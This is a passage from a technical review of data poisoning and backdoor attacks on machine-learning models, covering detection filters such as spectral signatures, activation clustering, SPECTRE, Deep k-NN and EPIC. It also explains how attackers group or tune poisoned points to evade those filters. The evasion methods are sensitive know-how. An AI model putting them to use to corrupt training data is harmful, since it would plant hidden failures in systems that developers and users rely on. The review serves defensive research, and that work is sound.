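where σ² is the largest variance within either group in any direction. "Separates" here means that, for some threshold, less than a share p of the clean points score above it and less than a share p of the poisoned points score below it. With σ = 1, the condition requires a distance of about 11 when 5% of the class is poisoned and about 24 when 1% is. So the guarantee is harder to obtain when the attacker uses fewer points.

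The filter was tested on CIFAR-10. The poisoned images came from one class but carried a small mark and another class's label. When 500 of them were added to a class of 5,000, the filter left at most 7 in each of the eight main tests. When 250 were added, it left none in four tests and between 7 and 57 in the others. Even with 57 left, retraining cut the attack's success rate from 74.2% to 2.0%. In every main test, the success rate after retraining was within a percentage point of the rate at which a network trained on clean data makes the same mistake.

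The filter still discards a lot of clean data. A developer who expects up to 500 poisoned images and doesn't know the target class removes 750 images from each of the ten classes, so at least 7,000 of the 7,500 removed images are clean. But accuracy on ordinary test images stayed between 92% and 93%, about the same as for a network trained on clean data.

The same method failed on raw pixels, which supports the explanation that training amplifies the trigger. It worked even when Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into one class, "pets", which increased the natural variation that might have hidden the poison. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the method to models trained on program code.

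All these image tests used wrong labels. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), which used correctly labelled images, reports that the filter flagged 135 of 800 images and in most tests found none of the 100 poisoned ones. A random selection of 135 images would have included about 17 poisoned ones.

### Activation clustering

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) look for a separate group of points within a class rather than for extreme individual points. A network may label both a real speed limit sign and a stop sign with a sticker as "speed limit", but it responds to features of speed limit signs in the first case and to features of a stop sign together with the sticker in the second. This difference should be visible in the activations, the outputs of the network's units.

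They train a network on the untrusted data and record the activations of its last hidden layer for each image. They compress these to ten numbers per image, then divide each class into two clusters with an algorithm called k-means. The algorithm always produces two clusters, even in a clean class, so the developer must also decide whether either cluster is poisoned. Chen and colleagues propose three tests:

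- Relative size. Clean classes split fairly evenly, with 70/30 the most uneven result, while a class with 15% poison usually split 85/15. This test assumes that the poison is a minority of the class.
- Silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. Poisoned classes usually scored higher, but in one case the poisoned and clean versions of a class both scored 0.09.
- Reclassification. The developer trains a new model without the suspect cluster and uses it to classify the images in that cluster. If more of them go to some other class than to the class on their label, the cluster is probably poisoned.

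Reclassification was the most reliable test, though it requires training another model. It depends on the poisoned examples being mislabelled. A new model should recognise a stop sign that somebody has labelled "speed limit", but it would classify a correctly labelled poisoned bird as "bird", which matches the label, so the test would not flag the cluster.

On handwritten digits with 10% of each class poisoned, clustering the activations separated poisoned from clean images with nearly 100% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. Activation clustering made no errors on traffic signs, or on film reviews poisoned by adding a trigger, the invented signature "travelerthehorse", to the end of positive reviews and labelling them negative.

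These attacks all used a lot of poisoned data. For the traffic signs, Chen and colleagues couldn't plant the backdoor with 10% or less of the target class poisoned, so they tested the filter at 15% and 33%. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) adds that subtler triggers, such as a single pixel on CIFAR-10 images, leave the poisoned and clean points poorly separated in feature space.

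### When natural variation hides the poison

The spectral filter can fail when clean images naturally vary widely. Suppose the clean features have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, and the poisoned points are shifted by 8 in the second direction. Adding 125 poisoned points to 5,000 clean ones raises the variance in the second direction from 1 to about 2.5. The variance in the first direction is still 100, so the filter scores points along that direction and removes extreme clean points.

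*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by whitening the features, rescaling them so that the clean data has a variance of 1 in every direction. In the example, this lowers the variance in the first direction to 1 and leaves it at 2.5 in the second, so the poison now lies in the direction of greatest variance.

But the developer doesn't know which points are clean. Whitening with the variance of all the data would scale the second direction down from 2.5 to 1 as well, and the main direction would no longer reveal the poison. SPECTRE therefore uses robust statistics, methods that estimate the average and the variances of the clean data even when some points are poisoned. These methods need far more points than a class usually contains. In the experiments, the networks produced 4,096 features for each image, but each class had only 5,000 clean images, so SPECTRE first reduces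 the features to a smaller number of directions, which it chooses automatically.

It then gives each whitened vector h the score

*(h · Qh) / Tr(Q), where Q = exp(α(S − I) / (‖S‖ − 1)).*

S is the covariance matrix of the whitened data, which describes how much the data varies in each direction. ‖S‖ is the largest of those variances, and I is the identity matrix. Tr(Q) is the sum of Q's diagonal entries and keeps the weights on a common scale. α controls how much extra weight the score gives to directions with high variance. At α = 0 all directions count equally, and as α grows the score approaches the squared distance along the direction of highest variance alone. Hayase and colleagues use α = 4, which in the example gives the second direction e⁴, or about 55, times the weight of the first.

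They compared the filters on CIFAR-10, using a single-pixel trigger on images of trucks labelled "deer". The table shows the attack's success rate after filtering and retraining.

| Poisoned images | No filter | Spectral signatures | Clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 0.1% |
| 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 84.2% | 0.0% |

Clustering did badly even though Hayase and colleagues specified which cluster to filter. Spectral signatures failed with 250 poisoned images, although Tran and colleagues had found the method effective with that number. The triggers Tran and colleagues used included larger shapes as well as single pixels, which may partly explain the difference.

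With 125 poisoned images, spectral filtering appears to have made the attack stronger. Hayase and colleagues attribute this to the filter removing clean images. But those removals could have raised the poisoned share of the class only from 2.4% to about 2.5%, so random differences between training runs may also have contributed.

SPECTRE needed its robust estimates to remove most of the poisoned images. With 125 poisoned images, it removed 124, but only 51 when it whitened the data with the ordinary covariance and none when it skipped whitening. It also removed every poisoned image in nine tests of the label-consistent backdoor.

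These results all come from one dataset. The developer also has to estimate how many images are poisoned. None of the attackers optimised their images against SPECTRE, although some used several triggers at once to spread the poison over more directions.

In a more recent survey, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) conclude that spectral and activation filters are effective against many attacks that use wrong labels or a fixed patch, but that many classical sanitisation tools perform poorly when the trigger differs from image to image. A likely reason is that such triggers don't all shift the features in the same direction, so the poisoned points may not form a distinct cluster or a strong spectral signature.

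## Avoiding detection as a constraint on the attacker

An attacker who expects a filter can treat it as another rule about which points are allowed. In the two-level problem, the feasible set F then contains only points that satisfy

*s(x, y) < τ,*

where s is the outlier score and τ is the threshold for points labelled y. Koh and colleagues built attacks around this constraint and tested them against the centroid, slab, loss, SVD and k-NN filters.

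The constraint is hard to handle because a developer without trusted data fits the filter to the whole training set. Adding poisoned points therefore shifts the filter's averages and thresholds, which changes which poisoned points pass. Koh and colleagues simplified the problem by designing the attack as if the filter removed no clean points. This assumption favours the developer, because a cleverer attacker might place points that make the filter discard valuable clean data.

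Most of Koh and colleagues' experiments used SVMs with two classes. The attacker could add poisoned points equal to at most 3% of the clean data and controlled both their inputs and their labels. Each of the five filters removed 5% of each class. Koh and colleagues ran the filters separately on the same poisoned data and judged an attack by its result against whichever filter worked best, so the attacker had to prepare for all five.

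### Why grouped points look normal

The k-NN filter classifies points in a tight group as normal because they have close neighbours, and the SVD and loss filters tend to adapt to the group.

The loss filter adapts to the poisoned data because training changes the losses it uses. Fitting one isolated poisoned point lowers the total training loss only a little, so the model may leave that point with a high loss. If thirty poisoned points sit in the same place, fitting one fits them all and lowers the total loss thirty times as much. Once the model fits them, their losses are low.

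A developer could delete exact duplicates, but Koh and colleagues point out that an attacker can add a little random noise to the copies so that they differ but stay close together.

### Why two distinct points are enough

Koh and colleagues prove that grouping the poisoned points, rather than spreading them throughout the feasible set, doesn't weaken the attack on two common linear classifiers, the two-class SVM and logistic regression. The theorem assumes that the feasible set is fixed and that its part for each class is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two allowed points contains only allowed points. Under those conditions, if some set of poisoned points makes the developer learn parameters θ, then a set of the same size or smaller can do so with only two distinct points, one in each class.

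The SVM case is the easier one to follow. An SVM's loss on a point is

*max(0, 1 − y(θ · x)),*

with labels y of +1 and −1. When this loss is above zero, the point contributes a gradient of −yx, which depends on the point's position and label but not on θ. Suppose three poisoned points labelled +1 lie at (1, 2), (3, 0) and (2, 4), all with losses above zero. Their gradients add up to (−6, −6). Three copies of their average, (2, 2), give exactly the same total.

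The average of the three points is also allowed, because the feasible set is convex. Its loss is above zero too, because 1 − y(θ · x) changes linearly between points. Training stops where the gradients of all the points balance, so replacing the three points with three copies of their average leaves the trained model unchanged. Doing the same for the other class leaves two distinct points, one per class. The proof is harder for logistic regression, because the size of each point's gradient depends on θ, but Koh and colleagues show that the available gradients still have the necessary geometry.

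The theorem may require a fractional number of copies, which the attacker has to round. The feasible set also changes when the attacker replaces scattered points with grouped ones, although this usually helps the attacker. The k-NN filter's feasible set isn't convex, since the filter may reject points between two clusters of allowed points, but repeated points pass it anyway. The attacker needs more distinct points when there are more classes, with k(k − 1) for an SVM with k classes, or 90 for the ten handwritten digits.

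### Why stable filters need optimisation

Grouping doesn't help against the more stable centroid and slab filters. Suppose the two classes are the same size and the attacker puts all the poison in one of them. The poisoned points then amount to 6% of that class's clean points. If they all lie at the edge of the centroid filter, a distance τ from the average, they shift the average by 0.06τ/1.06, which is less than 6% of τ.

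That stability also makes the filters predictable. The attacker can calculate the allowed region from the clean data and search it for the most damaging points, expecting the region to be almost the same when the developer runs the filter. Recalculating the region during the search added only a few percentage points to the test error on the Enron emails. It mattered more on MNIST-1-7, a set of handwritten 1s and 7s, when Koh and colleagues raised the poison to 30% of the clean data. Test error then rose by 1.1 points with a fixed region and by 7.5 points with recalculation.

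Text adds another constraint because word counts must be whole numbers. Koh and colleagues first allow fractional counts, then randomly round each one up or down. A count of 0.5 becomes 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its average stays the same but its average square rises from 0.25 to 0.5. Over thousands of words, these increases could put the email farther from the centroid than the filter allows. They therefore limit the expected squared distance after rounding, which raised the error on Enron by a few points.

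### Three ways to search

Koh and colleagues developed three approximate methods for the search. One of them, the influence attack, estimates how moving each poisoned point would change the trained model, then moves the point in the direction that raises the test loss. If the point leaves the feasible set, the attack returns it to the nearest allowed position. The attack is slow and can get stuck at a poor local solution.

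The other two methods first choose "decoy" parameters, the parameters of a bad model that the attacker wants the developer to learn. A useful decoy misclassifies many test points but still fits the clean training data fairly well, because otherwise a small amount of poison could not make it the best fit. Koh and colleagues found candidate decoys by training on the clean data together with mislabelled test points.

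The KKT attack, named after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions for an optimum, looks for allowed points whose gradients cancel the gradients of the clean data at the decoy parameters. If the cancellation is exact, training produces the decoy model. The min-max attack repeatedly adds an allowed point that has a high loss under the current model and a low loss under the decoy, which moves the model towards the decoy.

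Decoys also help the attacker evade the loss filter. The filter's scores depend on the developer's final model, which the attacker doesn't know in advance. If the attack works, that model will be close to the decoy, so the attacker can require every poisoned point to have a low loss under the decoy. An earlier version of the min-max attack without this requirement reached only 10.0% error on Enron, because the loss filter removed its points. The version with decoys reached 23.7%.

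| Attack | Enron error with 3% poison | Time to reach 17% error |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | 18.3% | 286 minutes |
| KKT | 22.5% | 27 seconds |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 28 minutes |

### Which datasets and filters held

The damage varied greatly between datasets. IMDB contains film reviews that the classifier sorts into positive and negative, and Dogfish contains dog and fish images represented by a neural network's features.

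| Dataset | Training points | Features | Clean error | Error with 3% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 13,007 | 784 | 0.7% | little change |
| Dogfish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1.3% | 8% |
| Enron | 4,137 | 5,116 | 2.9% | 23.7% |
| IMDB | 25,000 | 89,527 | 11.9% | 29.2% |

The first two rows come from the influence attack and the last two from min-max. Koh and colleagues didn't run the faster attacks on MNIST-1-7 or Dogfish, for which Steinhardt, Koh and Liang had already proved upper limits on the damage. They suggest that Enron and IMDB are easier to attack because they have more features and their classes are harder to separate, but they don't settle the question. The number of features per training point can't fully explain the difference, since Dogfish and Enron have similar ratios but very different results.

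The min-max attack also works with more than two classes. On all ten handwritten digits, it raised the error from 7.5% to 13.7% against the loss filter and to 15.2% against the centroid filter.

The filters contributed very unequally:

- The centroid filter was essential. Without a limit on distance, even a small number of poisoned points can change the model arbitrarily.
- The slab filter lowered the attacker's result by a few percentage points on every dataset. This mattered most on the two image datasets. With 1% poison and no slab filter, error reached 4% on MNIST-1-7 and 8% on Dogfish. With the slab filter, MNIST-1-7 hardly changed and Dogfish reached 5%.
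- The loss filter took a few points off the influence attack on Enron, mainly by catching points that rounding had made worse. A word count of 0.01 occasionally becomes 1, and if the classifier gives that word a large weight, the point's loss jumps.
- The k-NN and SVD filters added almost nothing. The attacks would have worked equally well without them.

None of these attacks is clean-label, so the poisoned points may carry labels that a person would reject. The results therefore apply where there is too much data for people to inspect. The attacker also needed to control the inputs. When Koh and colleagues added test points with flipped labels, without changing the inputs, the attack was much less effective against the filters.

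### How much the attacker had to know

The attacker in these experiments knows the clean training data, the test set and the developer's training procedure. Assuming this much knowledge is usually justified as a worst case. Koh and colleagues add that an attacker who wants errors on particular inputs, such as every article from one website, already knows the test inputs because the attacker chose them.

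That point doesn't apply to the test set in an indiscriminate attack. The attacks used the test points to choose decoys or step sizes, and the researchers measured the damage on the same points. Enron has only 1,035 test emails, so the reported error may overstate the damage to new emails from the same source.

Koh and colleagues tested what happens when the attacker is wrong about the training procedure, including the amount of regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model's parameters small. When the developer used a tenth of the regularisation that the attacker expected, the influence attack caused less than 10% error against the centroid filter, while the min-max attack still caused 22%. More regularisation generally increased the damage against that filter. A heavily regularised model has less freedom to fit both the poison and the clean data, so it fits the clean data less well.

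They also tested the attacks against a developer who trained with a single pass through the data and one who used logistic regression instead of an SVM. All three attacks remained effective against every filter except the loss filter, which reduced the damage significantly in both cases. A point that looks ordinary under the model the attacker expected may have a high loss under the model the developer actually trains. So the attacker's uncertainty about the training procedure protects the developer mainly when the filter depends on the trained model.

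All these attacks also rely on the developer finding the one set of parameters that minimises the training loss. Neural networks have many local minima, and the random starting point can affect which one training reaches. Koh and colleagues left open whether their attacks would work on such models.

They doubt that a better outlier detector would solve the problem. For many natural distributions, including the bell curve, even a filter with a perfect model of the clean data cannot stop an attacker from shifting the data's averages. The thirty points at 3 in the earlier toy example show why, because each could have come from the clean data.

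### Detectability as a cost

A filter's threshold is a hard constraint, so the attacker rejects any point that violates it, however much damage the point would do. A soft constraint allows violations but subtracts a penalty from the attacker's score. Similarly, for perturbations, a norm bound is a hard constraint and the distance penalty in *Poison Frogs!* is a soft one.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that soft constraints describe detection better than hard ones. An attacker may not know which filter the developer uses, and even a known filter can have a rejection region too complicated to use in an optimisation. Attackers also differ in how much risk they will accept. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues cite the clean-label attacks and *Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets* (2019) as examples of earlier work on classifiers that considered detectability, but they found no adequate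 treatment of it for regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a class.

In regression, an attacker can change a label by a small amount, which isn't possible when the labels are classes such as "bird" and "frog". If an attacker changes a loan's recorded interest rate from 12% to 12.5%, for example, no one could tell that the label is wrong by looking at the loan. It therefore makes sense to limit the size of changes to labels as well as inputs. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues let the attacker change both.

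The attacker chooses poisoned points to maximise

*αA − (1 − α)R,*

where A is the model's error on a validation set, R is the risk of detection and α is between 0 and 1. At α = 1 the attacker cares only about damage. Suppose one set of points has a damage score of 0.9 and a risk of 0.8, while another has a damage score of 0.5 and a risk of 0.1. At α = 0.7 the first set wins, by 0.39 to 0.32. At α = 0.3 the second wins, by 0.08 to −0.29.

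The risk function compares the poisoned points with two copies of the regression line fitted to clean data. One copy is shifted up by σ and the other down by σ, where σ is the typical distance of a clean point from the line, measured as a standard deviation. R is the product of the poisoned points' average losses under the two shifted lines. For a single point whose label is a distance e from the clean line, this gives

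*R = (e² − σ²)² / 4.*

| Distance from the clean line | 0 | σ | 2σ | 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk, with σ = 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 2.25 | 16 |

The risk is lowest at a distance of σ and rises steeply beyond it. (The paper describes the function as penalising points near the two shifted lines, but its formula gives them the lowest risk.) If the clean data follow a bell curve, about a third of clean points lie farther than σ from the line, so a poisoned point at that distance isn't unusual. Basing risk on distance from the clean line would be simpler, but the most cautious attacker would then place points on the line, where they would do little to move it.

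The two parts of the objective can differ greatly in scale. In a synthetic example without correction, the poisoned points jumped from extreme outliers at α = 1 to ordinary-looking points at α = 0.6, and lowering α further made little difference. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues therefore divide the risk by the largest value it reaches when the attacker ignores detection, and divide the damage by the model's error before the current batch of poison. With this scaling, the points move gradually towards the clean data as α falls.

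### When filtering makes the model worse

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested linear regression on four datasets: interest rates on peer-to-peer loans, heart disease, Boston house prices and the energy use of household appliances. The training sets ranged from 253 to 9,868 points. They also tested small neural networks on the loan and heart datasets. The share of poison in the training data ranged from 0% to 45%, a far higher maximum than Koh and colleagues allowed. The results are averages over ten random splits of the data.

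The attacker knew the data and the model but not the defence. The first three defences were:

- TRIM, which repeatedly fits a model and keeps the points with the smallest errors.
- SEVER, which scores points by their gradients, using singular value decomposition.
- Huber regression, which limits the influence of large errors without necessarily removing any points.

The researchers measured each defence by its gain, the percentage by which it lowers the poisoned model's test error. The gain is 25% if the error falls from 0.20 to 0.15, and −25% if it rises to 0.25.

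When α was 0.1, the most cautious setting, most defences had negative gains. Even at α = 1, where the poisoned points were easiest to spot, some defences helped only when poison made up less than about 15% of the data. Huber regression performed poorly at every setting on all datasets except appliances. The neural networks were even harder to protect on the loan data.

TRIM can make the error from poisoning worse, as a toy example shows. Suppose the model is an average and the clean data consist of 14 points at each of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, so the correct average is 0. The attacker adds 30 points at 1, a value that many clean points share, which moves the average to 0.3. Even if the developer knows that 30 points are poisoned, TRIM removes the wrong ones. The 30 points with the largest errors are all clean: the 14 at −2, the 14 at 2 and two of those at −1. Removing them raises the average to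 about 0.46. Repeating the procedure on all 100 points removes the same 30.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues saw the same failure in a synthetic regression example, where TRIM removed several clean points and no poisoned ones. Even when given the exact number of poisoned points, TRIM began to miss some once they made up about 24% of the data. The researchers' explanation is that enough poison shifts the model so far that clean points have larger errors than poisoned ones.

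However, the negative gains partly reflect the defences' settings. Because the attacks used poisoning fractions of up to 45%, the defences were set to reject 40% of the training points. If only 5% of the data is poisoned, a filter that removes 40% must discard at least 37% of the clean points. A developer who expected less poison would use a milder setting and might lose less accuracy. But choosing the right setting requires an estimate of the poisoning fraction, which developers rarely have.

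### BayesClean

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues designed their own defence, BayesClean, so that the developer wouldn't need that estimate. It uses Bayesian linear regression, which gives each prediction a variance as well as an average:

*variance = 1/β + xᵀΣx.*

The range of labels that BayesClean treats as normal depends on the estimated noise in the labels and the uncertainty about the model's parameters. When poisoned points disagree with the clean data, no line fits both well, so the estimated noise grows and the range widens. TRIM instead removes a fixed number of points, however the errors are distributed.

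BayesClean accepts points close to the predicted value, flags those somewhat farther away for inspection and rejects the rest. The boundaries are 0.5 and 1.5 standard deviations, and the researchers kept them the same for every dataset and poisoning fraction. In the experiments they also rejected the flagged points. This is severe, because if the noise follows a bell curve, only about 38% of clean points lie within half a standard deviation of the prediction. (The inequality printed in the paper compares absolute values, which is not quite the same rule.)

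BayesClean performed more steadily than TRIM, SEVER and a related method called Proda, which mostly did well when there was little poison and worse as it increased. Once poison exceeded 20% to 30% of the data, BayesClean did better than most of the other methods tested, even when the attacker tried to avoid detection. DUTI, which uses a small set of trusted data, also performed well except on the Boston data. On the neural networks, BayesClean was competitive in most cases, but many of the gains were negative.

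BayesClean therefore looks most useful when a large share of the data is poisoned, for example because many sensors of the same model share a security flaw. The comparison doesn't show how well it would work against an attacker who knew its rule. The cautious attacks aim for a distance of about one standard deviation from the clean line, which is outside BayesClean's inner boundary. An attacker who knew the boundary could aim for a smaller distance, though each point would then do less damage.

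### Hiding within a model's ordinary errors

*Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (Hu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) applies a similar trade-off to world models. A world model is a neural network that predicts how an environment will respond to an action, which lets a robot, for example, compare possible movements before making one. Developers may update such a model with recordings from robots already in use. Each recording includes a state, an action and the next state.

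SWAAP changes only the recorded next state, in up to 10% of the recordings. The model learns to predict the next state, so it serves as the label, and the attacker can change it slightly, as in regression. SWAAP first searches for a world model that leads to bad plans but stays close to the true environment. It then uses gradient matching to find changes that push the developer's model towards that world model.

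The second step minimises a weighted sum of two terms. One measures how far the gradient of the poisoned data is from the desired direction. The other, for each altered recording, is

*(‖s̃ − s‖ − ‖p − s‖)²,*

where s is the true next state, s̃ is the false one and p is the clean model's prediction. This term is zero when the false state is as far from the true state as the clean model's own prediction is. Like the risk function for regression, it treats an error of ordinary size as safer than no error at all. The weight on this term is again called α, but here a high α means more stealth, the opposite of its meaning for Carnerero-Cano and colleagues.

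Hu and colleagues tested the poisoned data with a CUSUM detector, which adds up prediction errors along a sequence of recordings and raises an alarm when the total gets too high. On a task where a simulated robot arm pushes an object, the detector had an AUROC of 0.864 at α = 0.1 and caught 40% of the poison with a false-alarm rate of 6%. At α = 0.9, its AUROC fell to 0.509, barely better than chance, and it caught 8%. On a walking humanoid task, it caught 10% of the poison at α = 0.9, the same as its false-alarm rate.

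TRIM didn't help either. It made the attack more damaging on the humanoid task, and Hu and colleagues suspect this was because TRIM removed clean recordings.

The stealthy attacks did moderate damage, reducing the agent's total reward by between 4% and 25% across twelve tasks, with an average of 13%. Directly replacing the developer's model with the harmful target, which an attacker limited to data cannot do, reduced it by an average of 39%. On the pushing task, SWAAP lowered the reward by 8%, whereas a comparison attack based on random perturbations lowered it by 17%. So at this level of stealth, searching for a harmful target doesn't always do more damage than random perturbations, although it usually did when Hu and colleagues relaxed the stealth requirement.

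The altered data was harder to notice than the altered model. On the pushing task, poisoning raised the training data's average deviation from the clean model's predictions from 0.080 to 0.081, while the trained model's prediction error in use rose from 0.080 to 0.171. A developer who monitors the updated model could notice the higher error, but perhaps only after the robot has begun to behave badly.

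A mismatch between consecutive recordings can also reveal the attack. The next state in one recording is the starting state in the following one, so the two differ if the attacker changes only the first copy. Hu and colleagues tested a version that changes both. With 5% of the recordings poisoned, it reduced the humanoid's reward from 868 to 784, about 10%.

These results assume that the attacker has the developer's original model, including its parameters. The detectors were general-purpose and not adjusted for this attack, and Hu and colleagues don't rule out that stronger detectors would find it.

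### What stealth costs

The three studies do not provide a single measure of how much an attacker gives up to avoid detection. The weight α measures how much the attacker cares about detection, not how likely detection is, and its scale depends on how each study defines damage and risk. A drop in AUROC from 0.864 to 0.509 is easier to interpret, but it applies to one detector on one task.

Attackers can evade some filters with almost no loss of effect. Koh and colleagues' attacks passed the k-NN and SVD filters by grouping poisoned points together, and the two-point theorem explains why this took no extra poison. Passing the slab filter made the attack much weaker on the image datasets. With 1% poison, it lowered the resulting error on Dogfish from 8% to 5% and removed nearly all the damage on MNIST-1-7.

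The effect of stealth on damage also depends on whether the developer uses a filter. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues found that attacks with more weight on stealth did less damage to undefended models. With a filter, stealthier attacks can do more damage, because points that the filter removes do none. On Enron, requiring a low loss under the decoy raised the final error from 10.0% to 23.7%. An attacker who expects a filter may therefore benefit from stealth even if they only want to do damage.

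An attacker can also make up for weaker points by using more of them. Suppose again that the model is the average of 1,000 clean points centred on zero, and the attacker wants to move it by 0.087. The table shows how many poisoned points this takes if a filter limits their distance from zero.

| Largest allowed distance | Poisoned points needed | Share of the training data |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 3% |
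| 1.5 | 62 | 6% |
| 1 | 96 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 211 | 17% |
| 0.1 | about 6,700 | 87% |

At first, halving the allowed distance roughly doubles the number of poisoned points needed. As the distance approaches 0.087, that number grows without limit, because no quantity of poisoned points can pull an average past the points themselves. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that using more points at a shorter distance can be worthwhile for an attacker who has found a flaw in a common sensor and can compromise more of them with little extra effort. If the attacker controls a fixed 3% of the data, a tighter filter directly reduces the damage.

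## Whether small, correctly labelled changes pass the filters

Researchers often describe clean-label attacks as especially hard to detect. Abbasi and colleagues write that keeping the labels correct makes a backdoor much stealthier. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) write in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* that human labelling and checking cannot reveal such attacks. Whether the claim holds depends on whether the data is checked by a person, a filter on raw inputs or a filter in feature space.

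### People and raw-input filters

People do badly at finding small, correctly labelled changes. *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022) concludes that neither human inspection nor existing automated methods are precise enough for an effective defence. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, describe the human study, in which 48 professional annotators inspected examples of 16 attacks. They missed more than 86% of the poisoned points that had altered inputs and correct labels, which is close to what guessing would produce.

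A tight perturbation bound also helps poisoned images pass filters that measure distances between raw images. Under a bound of 8/255, a CIFAR-10 image's L2 distance from its class average can change by at most 1.74. By comparison, two unrelated photographs whose pixel values differ by 0.2 on average are at least 11 apart. An image that was well inside the filter's threshold before the attack will therefore almost always stay inside it.

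Raw-input filters can also measure properties other than distance. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) describes one that breaks each image into coarse and fine wave patterns and looks for patterns typical of backdoors. This filter could detect a faint but regular pattern that barely changes any distance. The developer trains the filter on synthetic images with a fixed set of such patterns, so it may miss new ones.

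Clustering raw images can fail to detect poisoned ones even when the change is visible. *Detecting Backdoor Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Heatmap Clustering* (2022) tested two versions of this method on a class in which a third of the images carried a small square sticker. The better version missed half of those images.

### Deep k-NN

An image altered within a pixel bound can still fail a filter in feature space. For example, when an attacker uses feature collision to make a model classify a particular image of a frog as a ship, the altered ship images lie near frog images in feature space but are still labelled "ship".

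Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019) used this mismatch in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*. Their filter finds each training point's k nearest neighbours in feature space and removes the point if its label isn't the most common one among them. The rule resembles Paudice and colleagues' label sanitisation, except that it works on a network's features and deletes points instead of relabelling them.

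Poisoned points that are grouped together pass a filter that measures the distance to the nearest neighbours, but they pass Deep k-NN only if k is small. Suppose 50 altered ships surround the frog. With k = 30, all of a poisoned ship's neighbours may be other poisoned ships. With k = 200, at most 49 of its neighbours can be poisoned ships, and most of the rest will be frogs. In general, n poisoned points cannot form a majority if k is more than 2n. The developer doesn't know n, so Peri and colleagues recommend a k of between one and two times the size of a class. If k is much larger, a clean point's neighbourhood extends beyond its own class, and the filter starts to remove too much clean data.

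The deep k-NN filter was tested on CIFAR-10 against 16 feature-collision attacks, each with 50 poisoned images, or 0.1% of the data. The attacks penalized distance from the original image but set no hard bound on the change, and they added a faint copy of the target. The filter removed 799 of the 800 poisoned images, and every attack then failed. It also removed 0.6% of the clean images, which is about 300 per attack, or six for each poisoned image. A centroid filter on the same features removed 395 poisoned images and stopped half the attacks.

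The second test used convex polytope attacks on a developer who fine-tunes with 500 images, five of them poisoned. The attacks used the original study's settings, including a perturbation bound of 25.5/255. Across 102 attacks, deep k-NN removed all 510 poisoned images and 4.3% of the clean images. The centroid filter removed 509 of the poisoned images, but also 9.1% of the clean images.

This result is less certain than for feature collision, because Zhu and colleagues' poisoned points only have to surround the target. The centred version in *Bullseye Polytope* withstood both filters better than convex polytope did. Stopping the attacks completely required discarding 26 images with Deep k-NN and 50 images (10% of the fine-tuning data) with the centroid filter.

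An attacker may also benefit from choosing a target in a rare class. If the training data contains few frog images, a poisoned ship image has fewer frog neighbours to outvote its label. Peri and colleagues found that the Deep k-NN filter became less reliable when the target's class was less than 70% as large as the others. Duplicating the images in the small class before filtering restored nearly perfect protection.

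### Gradient matching and EPIC

How far a poisoned image has to move in feature space depends on which layers the developer trains. If the developer trains only the last layer, an image's contribution to the gradient for class j is

*(pⱼ − yⱼ) f(x),*

where f(x) is the image's feature vector, pⱼ is the probability the model gives to class j, and yⱼ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. To imitate the gradient of a frog labelled "ship", a real ship therefore needs features that point in much the same direction as the frog's. If the developer trains every layer, the gradient has many more components. Gradient matching aligns only the images' combined gradient, so individual images may stay among the other ships.

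Yang and colleagues tested existing filters against gradient matching, with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and a perturbation bound of 8/255. In a short training run of 40 passes through the data, the attack succeeded 25% of the time without a defence and 21% after Deep k-NN. Spectral signatures lowered the rate to 17% and activation clustering lowered it to 9%, but activation clustering also reduced accuracy from 92.5% to 84.2%. In a standard run of 200 passes, spectral signatures and activation clustering cut the success rate from 45% to about 10%. Yang and colleagues did not test Deep k-NN in the longer run.

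Their own filter, EPIC, relies on the finding that many poisoned images have no effect. Among 500 poisoned images, the smallest group that still made an attack succeed was about 8% of the images when the developer trained from scratch and about 90% when the developer trained only the last layer. Their explanation is that a small perturbation can bring only some images' gradients close to the target's. Each of those images starts from a different photograph and moves towards the target along its own path, so for part of the training its gradient differs from those of the other images in its class and of the other poisoned images.

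EPIC checks for this isolation during training. After a warm-up period, it chooses representative images from each class, called medoids, so that every image has a gradient close to that of some medoid. It then assigns each image to its nearest medoid, deletes any medoid with no other image assigned to it, and repeats the process at intervals. For example, suppose the gradients of five images lie on a line at 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 5. With two medoids, the image at 5 becomes a medoid with no other images assigned to it, so EPIC deletes it. If there were a second poisoned image at 5.1, the two would share a medoid and EPIC would keep both.

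EPIC cut gradient matching's success rate in the 200-pass run from 45% to 2.3% when it chose 10% of the data as medoids each time, while accuracy fell from 95.0% to 92.5%. Choosing 30% lowered the success rate to 0.7% and accuracy to 87.1%. In the shorter run, with a perturbation bound of 16/255, choosing 10% cut the success rate from 90% to 10%, and choosing 20% cut it to zero. Deleting the images with the highest loss or the lowest confidence worked poorly because it discarded more clean images and left many of the effective poisoned ones.

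### Larger poisoning fractions

De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini (2024), in *Have You Poisoned My Data?*, tested these filters in a harder setting. The developer fine-tunes the last layer on 50 images from each of ten classes, and poisoned images of ships make up 14% of the data. The perturbation bounds range from 10/255 to 30/255.

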